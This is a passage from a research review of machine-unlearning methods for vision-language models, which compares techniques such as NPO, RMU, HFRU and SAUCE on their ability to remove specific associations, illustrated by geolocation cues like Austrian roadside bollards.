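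They then made the models unlearn the facts, using either text alone or text with images, and tested each result on both forms. The test photos were different from those used in unlearning, so a model couldn't pass by forgetting one particular picture. Of the four unlearning methods they tried, NPO, which trains a model to make the correct answer less likely, removed the most. These are the results when NPO could change all the weights of Qwen3-VL-8B:

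| Unlearning material | Accuracy when the question names the entity | Accuracy when the question shows the entity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text with images | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Text-only unlearning cut accuracy by 41% on written questions but by only 14% on questions with photos. Forgetting transferred better from images to text, though still incompletely. Across all four methods, each run in two versions, forgetting fell by an average of 21 percentage points when switching from text to images and by 12 when switching from images to text. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B showed the same asymmetry.

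In the NPO runs above, accuracy also fell by 12 to 15 points on related facts that the model was supposed to keep.

We would expect partial transfer if text and images share only some of the machinery. It doesn't prove that the model stores the fact twice, because the model could store it once and reach it by two routes. Training on text might then mostly block the route that starts from a name.

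Either way, the result matters for regional cues because a GeoGuessr guidebook is a convenient source for a forget set. A developer could train the model to forget the guidebook's sentences about bollards and find that it can no longer answer written questions about which countries use black caps. The same model might still place a photo of the bollard correctly, and a developer who tested it only with written questions would conclude that the unlearning had worked.

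The gap could be even wider for bollards than for people. A face doesn't show a birthplace, so a model shown a photo of Taylor Swift has to recall hers. But the encoder's output for a photo of an Austrian road may already carry a regional signal, which unlearning a sentence wouldn't remove. Unlearning from photos alone would leave the written fact partly intact, and a model that describes the bollard in words before answering could still use it. The safest forget set would include both photos and text.

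### Would changing the encoder work better?

HFRU, the method from *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, changes only the encoder. Its developers argue that tuning the language model removes words but leaves the visual concept in place. After such tuning, a model might no longer name the football manager Alex Ferguson in a photo but still answer yes when asked whether the photo shows him.

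They compared methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using the faces of ten people. After NPO, the model failed 99% of the time to name the people it was meant to forget, but it still identified them correctly on 99% of yes-or-no questions. After HFRU, it failed on 99.7% of naming questions and 96% of yes-or-no questions about those people, and it still recognised the others almost perfectly.

This comparison doesn't isolate the decoder, because the developers let NPO change both the vision and language parts. After NPO, the model could also name only 4% of the people it was meant to still recognize. Their comparison of HFRU with a version that trained the whole model is a better test. Forgetting on yes-or-no questions dropped sharply when the language model could change too. The developers attribute this to a shortcut in which training changes the words the model outputs instead of removing the concept.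 That is plausible, but neither comparison tunes the decoder alone.

Whether the model could still see a bollard afterwards depends on HFRU's two-stage training. HFRU first trains the encoder on captions in which another word replaces the target, such as "rabbit" for "dog". It then penalises the model for using the target word and rewards it for naming a broader category, such as "animal". The second stage matters a great deal, since after the first alone, 29% of answers about objects had nothing to do with the image.

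If the target were the Austrian style of bollard, the broader category would be "bollard" or "roadside post". The model would still recognise a bollard, but it might no longer recognise the black cap and the upright reflector.

It would make more sense to target the country, penalising "Austria" and rewarding "Europe" on photos where the bollard is the main clue. The encoder could earn the same reward by dropping whatever makes the scene look Austrian, which is the intended result, or by blurring the cap. Adding questions about the cap's colour to the retain set should discourage blurring. But if the link between the cap and Austria is in the language model, blurring the cap may be the only way a change to the encoder can break it.

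HFRU barely changed the model's average score on four general tests, which was 59.9 both before and after. This suggests that the model kept its overall ability to see, but the tests don't show whether it could still describe the parts of something it had forgotten.

### Can unlearning methods find the right weights?

On the evidence so far, the encoder probably supplies a rough region and the language model adds more specific knowledge. If so, removing cue associations precisely would require finding the relevant weights in both. Experiments on language models suggest that this is difficult, and that a successful edit is poor evidence that the right weights were found.

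Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, then tried to overwrite each fact at several layers. Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer that editors normally use and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked well at almost every layer, so editing can evidently override a fact without changing the place where it seems to be stored.

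Tracing might have pointed to the wrong places. Localisation methods are hard to check because nobody normally knows where a model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by training facts into known weights. They continued training two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups, three in the forget set and three in the retain set, and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

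After unlearning, a score measured how well the changes to the weights picked out the ones holding the details to forget, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A method given the correct weights in advance scored 0.915, yet the model's answers showed almost as much forgetting with SimNPO.

The difference mattered when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other people's details and tried to extract the forgotten addresses. The method given the location of the correct weights leaked the fewest, though SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driving licences. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that an answer can be changed from many places in a network, but a change in the wrong place may leave the original fact intact.

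Planted facts are easier to locate than natural ones because they are deliberately placed in known weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so neatly. A cue association learned from a huge number of photos and captions is probably more spread out than an invented email address.

Even when the exact weights holding a cue association are known, removing it may damage other abilities that depend on them. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia, keeping biology separate from other subjects to different degrees, and then made each model unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the least-separated model suffered about four times as much damage to other subjects as the best-separated models under two of the three unlearning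 methods, and about 1.3 times as much under the third.

The special training may have changed more than the separation, so this isn't a perfectly controlled test. It also had to happen while the models were learning, so it doesn't help with existing models.

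## Which methods could remove cue associations?

Most unlearning methods don't require anyone to know which weights hold an association. They train the model a little further on examples of what to forget and what to keep, and let the training work out which weights to change. Sarwar and colleagues give the general objective as:

J(θ) = F_forget(θ; D_f) + λ × F_retain(θ; D_r)

Here θ is the model's weights, D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. F_forget is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and F_retain rises as the model gets worse on the material it should keep. λ sets how much the retain set counts, so a larger λ favours preserving that material over forgetting. Training adjusts θ to minimise the total, J.

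For the Austrian bollard, an example in D_f could be a photo of the post, the question "Which countries use this?" and the answer "Austria". D_r would contain the same photo with the question "What colour is the cap?" and the answer "black", along with many unrelated photos.

Methods differ mainly in how they define F_forget and which weights they update. According to Sarwar and colleagues, many current methods first estimate which weights matter most to the forget set and then update only those. The poor scores in *LACUNA* suggest that these estimates may often be wrong.

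### Making the answer less likely

A model normally learns by reducing its loss, −log p(y|x), where x is the photo and question, y is the correct answer and p is the probability the model gives it. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. It minimises:

L_GA = average over D_f of log p(y|x)

In each training step, gradient ascent calculates how each weight affects the probability of "Austria" and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that probability. The model's loss is 0.22 when the probability is 80%, 4.6 when it is 1%, and 13.8 when it is one in a million. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

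In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a simple classifier to show that gradient ascent keeps changing the weights about as strongly after the model has forgotten the answer. The model's other abilities then break down, which they call catastrophic collapse. They tested this on *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent gave the best forgetting at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse.

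A collapsed model produces incoherent text. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, an answer about an author's career ended in "running running running". Such a model would no longer link the bollard to Austria, but it also couldn't describe the bollard.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_diff = −L(D_f) + L(D_r)

L is the average loss on each set. Each step now makes "Austria" less likely as the answer to one question and "black" more likely as the answer to another. But the forget term still has no lower bound, and the retain set may not protect everything that matters. In one TOFU run, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts. If the same pattern holds for bollards, the model is most likely to lose its other knowledge about them, such as their appearance and purpose.

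In *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues ran a test that resembles the bollard problem because the same images appear in both the forget set and the retain set. They taught Llama 3.2 Vision invented biographies for 400 synthetic faces. The model then had to forget the health and criminal records of 40 people but keep their other details. The first two columns below give the percentage of correct keywords in the model's answers. MME and POPE are general tests of image understanding.

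| Model | Private details | Other details of the same people | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 39.7 | 30.7 | 30.6 | 37.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0 | 7.7 | 23.0 | 20.1 |
| Gradient difference | 9.1 | 74.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Training to refuse | 0.4 | 61.4 | 18.6 | 45.5 |
| Never taught the private details | 15.8 | 47.1 | 23.5 | 29.2 |

Gradient difference made the model much better at the details in the retain set, because it kept training on them, but its general scores collapsed. Checking only the retain set would have made this look like a success. Teaching the model the biographies had already cut its MME score from 77.3 to 30.6, so a model with better general scores at the start might lose less. Even so, a retain set for bollards clearly also needs questions about other subjects.

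### Slowing down as the model forgets

NPO, which removed the most knowledge in the UNLINK-VL experiments, fixes the lack of a stopping point. Its loss is:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over D_f of log(1 + (p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x))^β)

p_ref is the probability that the original model gave the answer, and β is a positive number that controls how soon the training eases off. A step of NPO is a step of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

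W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1. It drops to 0.18 when "Austria" is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Training therefore focuses increasingly on the photos the model still places correctly. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues compared each unlearned model with one that had not been trained on the authors to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term produced answers that a statistical test did not distinguish from the comparison model's while largely preserving other abilities. Giving the retain term more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts.

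NPO is likely to fail on bollards by producing the same kind of guess. Its loss penalises one answer without specifying a replacement, so the probability taken from "Austria" goes to the next most plausible answer. On TOFU, NPO produced fluent sentences with the wrong details. That is acceptable for TOFU's invented authors, since a model never trained on them would also make up details, but a confident wrong country for a bollard would count as a failure.

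The next most plausible answer after Austria could be Slovenia, which is correct because Slovenia also uses the post. A forget set that lists only Austria would leave much of the association in place, so it has to cover every country that uses the post.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the vectors inside the model rather than on its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it to remove hazardous knowledge from language models. RMU uses two losses, both measured at one chosen layer:

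L_forget = average over D_f of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over D_r of ‖h(t) − h_ref(t)‖²

A token, t, is a piece of text or, in a vision-language model, a patch of the image. The layer produces the vector h(t) for it, and h_ref(t) is the vector from the original model. The vector u is a random direction picked once at the start, and c sets how far to push along it. The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance.

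In each step, the algorithm runs a forget example up to the chosen layer, measures how far its vectors are from c·u, and adjusts that layer and the two before it to reduce that distance. It also pulls the vectors for a retain example back toward their original values. After enough steps, a question about Austrian bollards produces large, meaningless vectors that the later layers can't use.

On Zephyr-7B, a small language model, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. Linear probes inside the model did little better than chance at recovering the answers, which is stronger evidence of removal than the model's answers alone. However, RMU also removed introductory virology, which the model was supposed to keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for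 Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this kind of weakness to pushing vectors without regard to which features they contain, and proposes a more selective version. Researchers still use the original as a baseline, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

A more worrying side effect is that unlearned models can fail on harmless questions that contain a forgotten term. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in general knowledge questions with a common term from the forget set. This reduced accuracy by 19% after RMU and by 51% after a version of NPO. They compare the term to the trigger in a backdoor attack, because the model has learned to malfunction whenever it appears. Adding a little random noise to the retained vectors during training recovered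 about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU and 61% for NPO.

They tested only language models, but a bollard could plausibly become a trigger too. A driver might ask the model to read a road sign and get nonsense because a black-capped post stands beside it. The retain set should therefore include many photos where the bollard is visible but irrelevant to the question.

Such a retain set creates a conflict for RMU. Many vision-language models process the photo before the question, so the photo's vectors are the same whatever the user asks. If the photo is in both sets, L_forget pushes those vectors towards c·u while L_retain holds them where they are. One way to avoid this would be to apply L_forget only to the question and answer tokens, where "which countries" and "what colour" do produce different vectors. The original RMU experiments avoided the conflict by using general Wikipedia text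 as the retain set. Closely related text worked less well in those experiments because it could reteach the model what it had just forgotten.

### Protecting what the model keeps

The methods so far protect retained knowledge by penalising damage to it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, try to rule out most of the damage in advance. They freeze the language model and train only the vision encoder and projector, in four steps:

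1. Run the retained photos through the original model and record x, the vector that enters each layer for each image patch.
2. Compute C = XᵀX / n, where X is a table with one of these n vectors in each row. From C, find the directions that the retained vectors hardly use.
3. Make those directions the rows of a matrix A, and freeze A.
4. Change the layer's weights from W to W + BA, training only B.

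The layer's output is now Wx + BAx. For a retained photo, x has almost no component in the directions that A picks out, so Ax is close to zero and the output barely changes, whatever values B takes. These directions form an approximate null space. A forgotten photo can have a larger component in them, which lets B change how the model represents it. A separate loss trains B to push the vector for a forgotten photo away from its original value and towards the average for retained photos.

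Wang and colleagues tested this on profiles of people. LLaVA's accuracy on photo questions fell from 76.0% to 44.2% for the people to forget, but only from 76.3% to 74.4% for the people to keep. With NPO, the accuracies were 54.0% and 65.1%. Scores on written questions didn't change, as expected with a frozen language model. Qwen2-VL lost more accuracy on the people to keep, falling from 71.8% to 63.3%.

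The null space accounts for only a small part of this. In a test on another benchmark, accuracy on retained photos was 45.0% when updates were restricted to the null space and 43.6% when they were restricted to a random set of directions. Using the null space also improved forgetting by about three points, but most of the forgetting came from the loss.

The method suits faces because the people to forget and the people to keep appear in different photos. A bollard photo belongs in both sets, because the model should still see the black cap but no longer link it to Austria. In a model like LLaVA, the vision encoder never receives the question, so it can't process the photo differently for each purpose. If the directions that represent the cap count as retained, training can't use them to break the link. If they don't, training could damage the model's ability to see the cap. The method could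 easily leave them out, because a cap covers so few patches that its directions would look almost unused next to those for road and sky.

The constraint might work better in the language model, where the vectors depend on the question. This is feasible in principle, because Wang and colleagues took the idea from work on editing facts in language models. It would help only to the extent that the language model, rather than the encoder, links the cue to the region.

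### Turning down a feature

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SAUCE*, leave all of the model's weights alone and change its activity as it processes an image. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a vector x from the vision encoder, it computes:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

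x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

z is the list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from them. The W and b terms are values it learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁. The first part rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second, with a strength set by α, penalises using many features. In LLaVA, each vector of 1,024 numbers becomes 65,536 possible features. Some have an obvious meaning, such as one that responds to trains and another that responds to violins.

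To find the features for a concept, Li and colleagues compare photos that contain it with photos that don't. They score each feature by its share of the total activity in the first group minus its share in the second, and select the highest-scoring features. When the model processes an image, they multiply those features by −0.5, rebuild the vector and pass it on.

The tests covered 60 concepts, including objects, sports, colours and materials. For objects and sports, LLaVA left the target concept out of 86.3% of its descriptions and denied seeing it in 91.5% of yes-or-no answers. It kept 90.6% of the other concepts in the same category, compared with 82.7% for colours, emotions and materials.

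The method often replaced the removed concept with a different one. With "bird" turned down, the model described a red-headed bird as a cat, and with "green" turned down, it described the tree as yellow. The negative factor may contribute to this, because ReLU never produces negative strengths, so the autoencoder never had to rebuild a vector from them in training.

The choice of comparison photos strongly affects which features are found for the Austrian bollard. Comparing photos of Austrian roads that have the bollard with photos of roads that have no posts would mostly identify features for posts in general. Comparing them with photos of roads that have other kinds of post would identify features for the black cap, but also for anything else that looks Austrian.

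If a single feature serves both "bollard" and "Austria", turning it down removes both. The model might overlook the post or call it a fire hydrant, and it might also fail to recognise Austria in photos with no bollard. Li and colleagues didn't test this. The nearest evidence is that between 7% and 17% of other concepts in the same category were also lost, depending on the model and the kind of concept.

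Even if the bollard and "Austria" had separate features, turning down "Austria" would leave the bollard feature intact but also discard the evidence from houses and hillsides. Researchers need to remove the link between the two features, and if the language model makes that link, the vision encoder has no feature for it. A sparse autoencoder inside the language model might find a feature that becomes active once the model has made the connection. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) takes this approach with text. Unlike RMU, this method lets researchers inspect which features they are changing.

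SAUCE may also lack features for small cues such as roadside posts, because Li and colleagues trained its autoencoder on one vector per image, chosen to capture the image as a whole. The model's weights stay the same, so removing the autoencoder restores all the knowledge. SAUCE therefore suppresses knowledge, like the steering of location answers that Chen and colleagues tested, but it could still help test whether the link is separable without using many resources.

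### What should the model answer instead?

Most of these losses define what the model should stop doing. A developer can also train it to give a new answer, and the choice affects what kind of forgetting results.

The simplest replacement is a refusal. Maini and colleagues train the model to answer the forget questions with responses such as "I don't know", alongside ordinary training on the retain set. The loss is bounded below, so minimizing it doesn't have to make the model collapse, and in Bhaila and colleagues' test this method removed nearly all the private details. But models trained this way tend to refuse other requests too. Zhang and colleagues found that they also claimed ignorance on commonsense questions, and Li and colleagues found that they often declined to describe an image at all.

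A refusal is also the wrong answer to many questions about a photo that contains a bollard. If a sign in the photo reads "Villach", the model should answer Austria, because that inference doesn't depend on the bollard. Refusals could also reveal that the model can still tell bollards apart, if it refuses only when it sees certain ones.

In Bhaila and colleagues' table, the model that was never taught the private details still got 15.8% of the keywords right, presumably by guessing. The model trained to refuse got 0.4%. A score near zero, well below that of a model that never learned the details, indicates that the model is avoiding the answer.

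Developers could also train the model to name a random region. If they pick one wrong country for each type of bollard, the model learns a false fact. If they pick a new country at random each time, the model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each country comes up. Drawing evenly from all countries would therefore teach it that an Alpine road is as likely to be in Kenya as in Austria.

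In a small experiment with two possible labels, Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget examples by replacing their labels with random ones. This was the only method they tried that never came close to a model trained without those examples, probably because that model wouldn't have answered 50–50.

The remaining option is to train the model to answer like someone who can see the post and knows the rest of the world, but never learned where such posts are found. Suppose the original model is 70% sure that a photo shows Austria. Without the bollard fact, the hills and houses might support 25% for Austria, 25% for Germany, 15% each for Slovenia and Czechia, and 20% for everywhere else. Call these target probabilities q(r), where r is a region. The forget loss is then:

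F_forget = sum over regions of q(r) × log(q(r) / p(r))

p(r) is the unlearned model's probability for each region. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so training has a clear place to stop. It doesn't push Austria below 25%, and in the Villach photo q would give Austria nearly all the probability. This fits the purpose best because it removes what the bollard contributes and leaves the other evidence alone. The forget set should also include answers in words, such as "probably central Europe, but I can't tell which country". Otherwise the model might have the right probabilities and still state one country flatly.

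The ideal source for q is a model that learned everything except where bollards are used, but nobody has one. Maini and colleagues could train the equivalent model for their fictional authors because they had invented them and controlled every sentence about them.

A developer could approximate q by editing posts of many different designs into the photo and averaging the original model's guesses about where it was taken. The average should give more weight to designs that are likely in that kind of scene, so the developer needs a good guidebook to the knowledge being removed. This method is better than covering the post, which also hides the fact that the road has reflective posts. Someone who has never learned the Austrian design can still see that fact, and it is weak evidence about the country.

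The original model's guesses also have to be well calibrated, so that guesses given a 25% probability are right about 25% of the time. If the original model is overconfident, the unlearned model will copy its overconfidence. If the developer wants to remove many cues, each target has to leave out all of them at once. Otherwise the model will keep learning to answer Austria from the road lines in the photo.

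Swapping designs might give a usable target for bollards and road markings, which can change without altering anything else about a place. Swapping makes less sense for plants and soil because different vegetation implies a different climate. It is unclear how much a model should be able to infer about that climate if it never learned which plants grow where.

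## Has narrow forgetting worked in vision-language models?

Researchers have made vision-language models forget one visual style, or a few faces, while keeping very similar ones. In most tests, though, the model either also lost related knowledge or could still use the forgotten knowledge when the question changed. None of the targets was a regional cue, but each experiment covers part of what removing one would involve.

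### Forgetting objects in one visual style

CLIP can recognise a car in a photograph, a painting or a sketch. In *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ability for one style and keep it for the rest. Their example is a self-driving car, which has to recognise real cars but shouldn't react to a car drawn on a billboard. This resembles the bollard problem, where the model also has to lose one association with an object while still recognising it.

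The standard approach combines two losses. For the styles to keep, it trains CLIP to name the right object. For the style to forget, it trains CLIP to give every object the same probability, by minimising:

L_forget = −average over forgotten images of (1/C) × sum over objects of log p(object)

Kawamura and colleagues tried to make CLIP forget one style of image in Office-Home, a collection of 65 kinds of object in four styles. The forget loss alone cut accuracy on the styles it was meant to keep to 2.8%. With both losses, accuracy on those styles was 80%, but CLIP still recognised 60% of the objects in the style it should have forgotten. Its vectors for a sketched car and a photographed car are so similar that changing one tends to affect the other.

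To pull the styles apart, they add a third loss:

L_style = γ × L_CE − λ × MMD²

A small classifier predicts each image's style from CLIP's vector, and L_CE is its error. MMD measures how far apart the vectors for different styles are, and γ and λ set the weight of each term. Minimising this loss moves the vectors for sketches away from those for photos, so that training can change one with less effect on the other. Another component adjusts to each image, because some drawings look almost like photos. With both additions, the classifier's accuracy rose from 25.8%, about chance, to 79.4%.

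These are the percentages of objects that CLIP recognised in Mini DomainNet, a collection of 126 kinds of object:

| Model | Sketches | Clip art | Paintings | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 72.5 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| After forgetting sketches | 20.6 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| After forgetting photos | 74.4 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 32.1 |

Forgetting sketches lowered accuracy on each of the other styles by less than two points. Photos were harder to forget, and accuracy on them in Office-Home fell only from 81.3% to 55.5%. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes photos more strongly because they dominate its training data.

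So forgetting can be narrow even when a model's vectors for two things start out close together. But the method would be hard to apply to bollards, because a bollard photo would again belong in both the forget set and the retain set. The method also makes the forgotten style easier to detect in CLIP's vectors. For geolocation, the equivalent would be an encoder that separates Austrian roads from other roads more clearly than before, which would help anyone trying to read the location from it. Kawamura and colleagues also train extra vectors and feed them into the encoder, so deleting those vectors should bring the knowledge back.

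*Open Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (2026) also criticises these tests for using the same kinds of object as the unlearning. A model that has forgotten sketches of 126 things might still recognise a sketch of something else. A bollard experiment would have the same weakness if its test photos showed the same roads as its forget set.

### Forgetting three faces and keeping seven

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, compared 13 unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model had to forget the faces of the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne. It had to remember the faces of seven other people, including another football manager, Arsène Wenger, and several more politicians.

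They asked for each person's name in two wordings, and also asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the photo showed Alex Ferguson. They measured general ability by averaging scores on four standard benchmarks. This table gives the results for eight of the methods, using the first wording for the naming questions. "Confirms" means the model answered yes when asked about the correct name.

| Model | Names people to forget | Confirms people to forget | Names people to keep | Confirms people to keep | General ability |
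|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.3% | 98.0% | 81.1% | 99.1% | 59.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 46.6 |
| NPO | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 54.6 |
| RMU | 46.0% | 76.7% | 40.6% | 94.3% | 59.4 |
| UNDIAL | 0.3% | 64.0% | 2.7% | 83.4% | 58.2 |
| RAZOR | 6.0% | 93.0% | 40.3% | 95.0% | 58.8 |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 88.7% | 21.3% | 95.0% | 26.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0% | 41.0% | 86.9% | 99.3% | 60.7 |
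| HFRU | 0.3% | 4.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 60.5 |

Most methods that stopped the model from naming the three people also stopped it from naming most of the other seven. Only three of the 13 methods avoided this: HFRU, the first stage of HFRU alone, and MMUnlearner, which updates only the weights that seem to matter more for the people being forgotten than for anything else. Even after MMUnlearner, the model confirmed the forgotten people's identities 41% of the time. Results could also depend on the wording of the prompt. After RMU, the model named the forgotten people in 46% of photos with one wording and in 2% with the other.

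HFRU, which changes only the vision encoder, was the only method that did well on every measure. This result is the best evidence so far that a model can lose a few specific visual associations while keeping similar ones. However, the researchers who ran this comparison also developed HFRU. They simplified some implementation details to keep the comparison consistent, and acknowledge that this may have slightly affected some methods' scores.

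UNDIAL trains a model to match its own original probabilities, but with a lower score for the answer to be forgotten. This roughly resembles training a model towards the probabilities it would have without the bollard fact. The model lost nearly all its ability to name the seven people it was meant to remember, yet its general score fell by less than two points, so general benchmarks alone would not have revealed the damage.

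### How much came back?

Lin and colleagues then gave the models a vague hint about each person, such as their profession. With the hint, models named the forgotten people 79% of the time after RMU, up from 46%, and 33% of the time after SLUG, up from 4%. The hint also helped the original model, which went from 77% to 90%, so not all of the increase is recovered knowledge. After HFRU or MMUnlearner, models still almost never named the forgotten people.

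Brief retraining restored more. After retraining on about a dozen photos, 1% of those showing the forgotten people, the SLUG model named these people 87% of the time and the RAZOR model 78%. The HFRU model named them only 16% of the time, but it confirmed them 61% of the time, up from 4%. The MMUnlearner model still named almost none of them but confirmed 75%.

The questions always gave the correct name, so confirmations may have risen partly because the model became more likely to answer yes. Lin and colleagues also had no comparison model that had never known these faces, so it isn't clear how much of the naming was recovery and how much was new learning. With 25% of the photos, the HFRU model named the forgotten people 97% of the time, but its accuracy in naming the people it was supposed to remember dropped to 47%. It may simply have started giving the three retrained names to everyone.

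Retraining also showed that UNDIAL had mostly suppressed the names of the people to keep, rather than erasing them. After training on 200 unrelated pictures, the model's naming of these people rose from 3% to 97%, while its naming of the forgotten people rose only to 27%. A test straight after unlearning would therefore have greatly overstated the lasting damage. These first 200 pictures helped retained knowledge for most methods, although Lin and colleagues conclude that training on unrelated pictures mainly harms it.

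### Refusing harmless questions

A model can also over-forget by refusing questions unrelated to the target. *SineProject* (Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey, 2025) examined this in LLaVA models made to forget harmful knowledge. After unlearning with plain preference optimisation, the 7-billion-parameter model refused every question, harmful or harmless. Its score on a measure of general ability fell only from 64.4 to 63.7, so here again a general test did not reveal the problem.

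Gradient ascent also scored 100% for refusing harmless questions, but the model was probably producing broken text rather than refusing. It registered no refusals on the harmful questions, and its answers had no overlap with the reference answers.

Using separate losses for forget examples with images and those with text alone brought the biggest improvement, cutting refusals of harmless questions from 100% to 30.3%. Adding SineProject, Garg and colleagues' method, cut them further to 25.8%. On the 13-billion-parameter model, SineProject made less difference, cutting refusals from 27.3% to 25.1%.

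Garg and colleagues attribute the refusals to the projector, which passes visual information to the language model. During ordinary unlearning, the projector becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that a small change to some weights has an enormous effect on its output while changes to others do almost nothing. Vision and language then drift out of alignment. SineProject freezes each original weight W and replaces it with:

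W + sin(ΔW)

Garg and colleagues train only ΔW and the bias terms within the projector, along with small adapters outside it. Because a sine always lies between −1 and 1, no weight in W can change by more than 1. This kept the condition number, which measures how unevenly the projector responds, below 1,000, whereas it exceeded a million in one layer under the baseline.

The projector became at least a thousand times better conditioned, but refusals fell by only 4.5 percentage points, so projector drift looks like a minor cause of the remaining refusals. With a similar refusal rate on street photos, a model would often decline to read a sign or describe a building.

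*Words Before Pixels* (2026) also treats the form of the forget examples as important, and converts some of them to text alone because unwanted behaviour usually appears in language and text puts less pressure on the visual pathway. It reports a better balance between forgetting and general ability. Text-only examples could help protect the model's visual perception of a bollard, but in the UNLINK-VL tests, text-only unlearning carried over poorly to photos.

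### Does unlearning damage reasoning?

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested narrow forgetting in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, using questions about people's profiles. Their models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which could leak a forgotten fact even when the final answer didn't. For example, a model that should have forgotten that someone lives in Japan might mention their home in Tokyo. A separate AI model judged whether the reasoning leaked the fact, and another judged whether the reasoning about other people was still valid and supported by evidence.

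Li and colleagues found that all the weight-changing methods they tested reduced the quality of the model's reasoning, even about people it should have remembered. R²MU, a method developed for text-only reasoning models, did worst and often left the model repeating "wait" or "thinking". They conclude that changing the weights inevitably disturbs reasoning.

Their evidence is weaker than that. The judge marks down unsupported statements, and a model that has lost some facts about a person will probably make more of them even if it reasons as well as before. The test would have to supply the missing facts to distinguish lost knowledge from worse reasoning.

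Their own method, R-MUSE, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activity while it answers:

1. Compare the activity when the model recalls a forgotten fact with the activity when it refuses. The main direction of difference is v.
2. On questions about other subjects, compare the activity when the model works step by step with the activity when it answers directly. The main directions of difference form the "reasoning retain subspace", which represents reasoning in general.
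3. When a new question arrives, calculate the change to make to the activity vector h:

Δh = g × (I − P) × v × (vᵀh)

The term vᵀh measures how much of the direction v is present in h. P projects onto the reasoning subspace, so multiplying by (I − P) removes the part of the change that lies in that subspace. The gate g is either 0 or 1. If at least 85% of the length of the question's vector lies in the reasoning subspace, g is 0 and the model answers as usual. A separate calculation sets how strongly to apply the change.

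On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R-MUSE reduced accuracy on the profiles to be forgotten from 60.7% to 32.5%, while accuracy on the profiles to be kept stayed at 54%. None of the weight-changing methods reduced accuracy on the profiles to be forgotten below 53.6%. With R-MUSE, the model's reasoning still revealed the facts to be forgotten in 48.2% of cases, down from 82.4%.

Without the reasoning subspace, accuracy on the profiles to keep dropped to 34.0%, but this version also lacked the gate. The protection might have come mainly from the gate leaving unrelated questions alone. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether forgetting and reasoning use separate directions.

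The gate would be a particular problem for geolocation. R-MUSE treats a question that lies mostly in the reasoning subspace as unrelated to the forget set. Working out a location from several cues is a reasoning task, so the gate might switch the method off when a user asks the model to think carefully about where a photo was taken. R-MUSE also leaves the weights unchanged, so it suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it.

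### Piecing a forgotten person together

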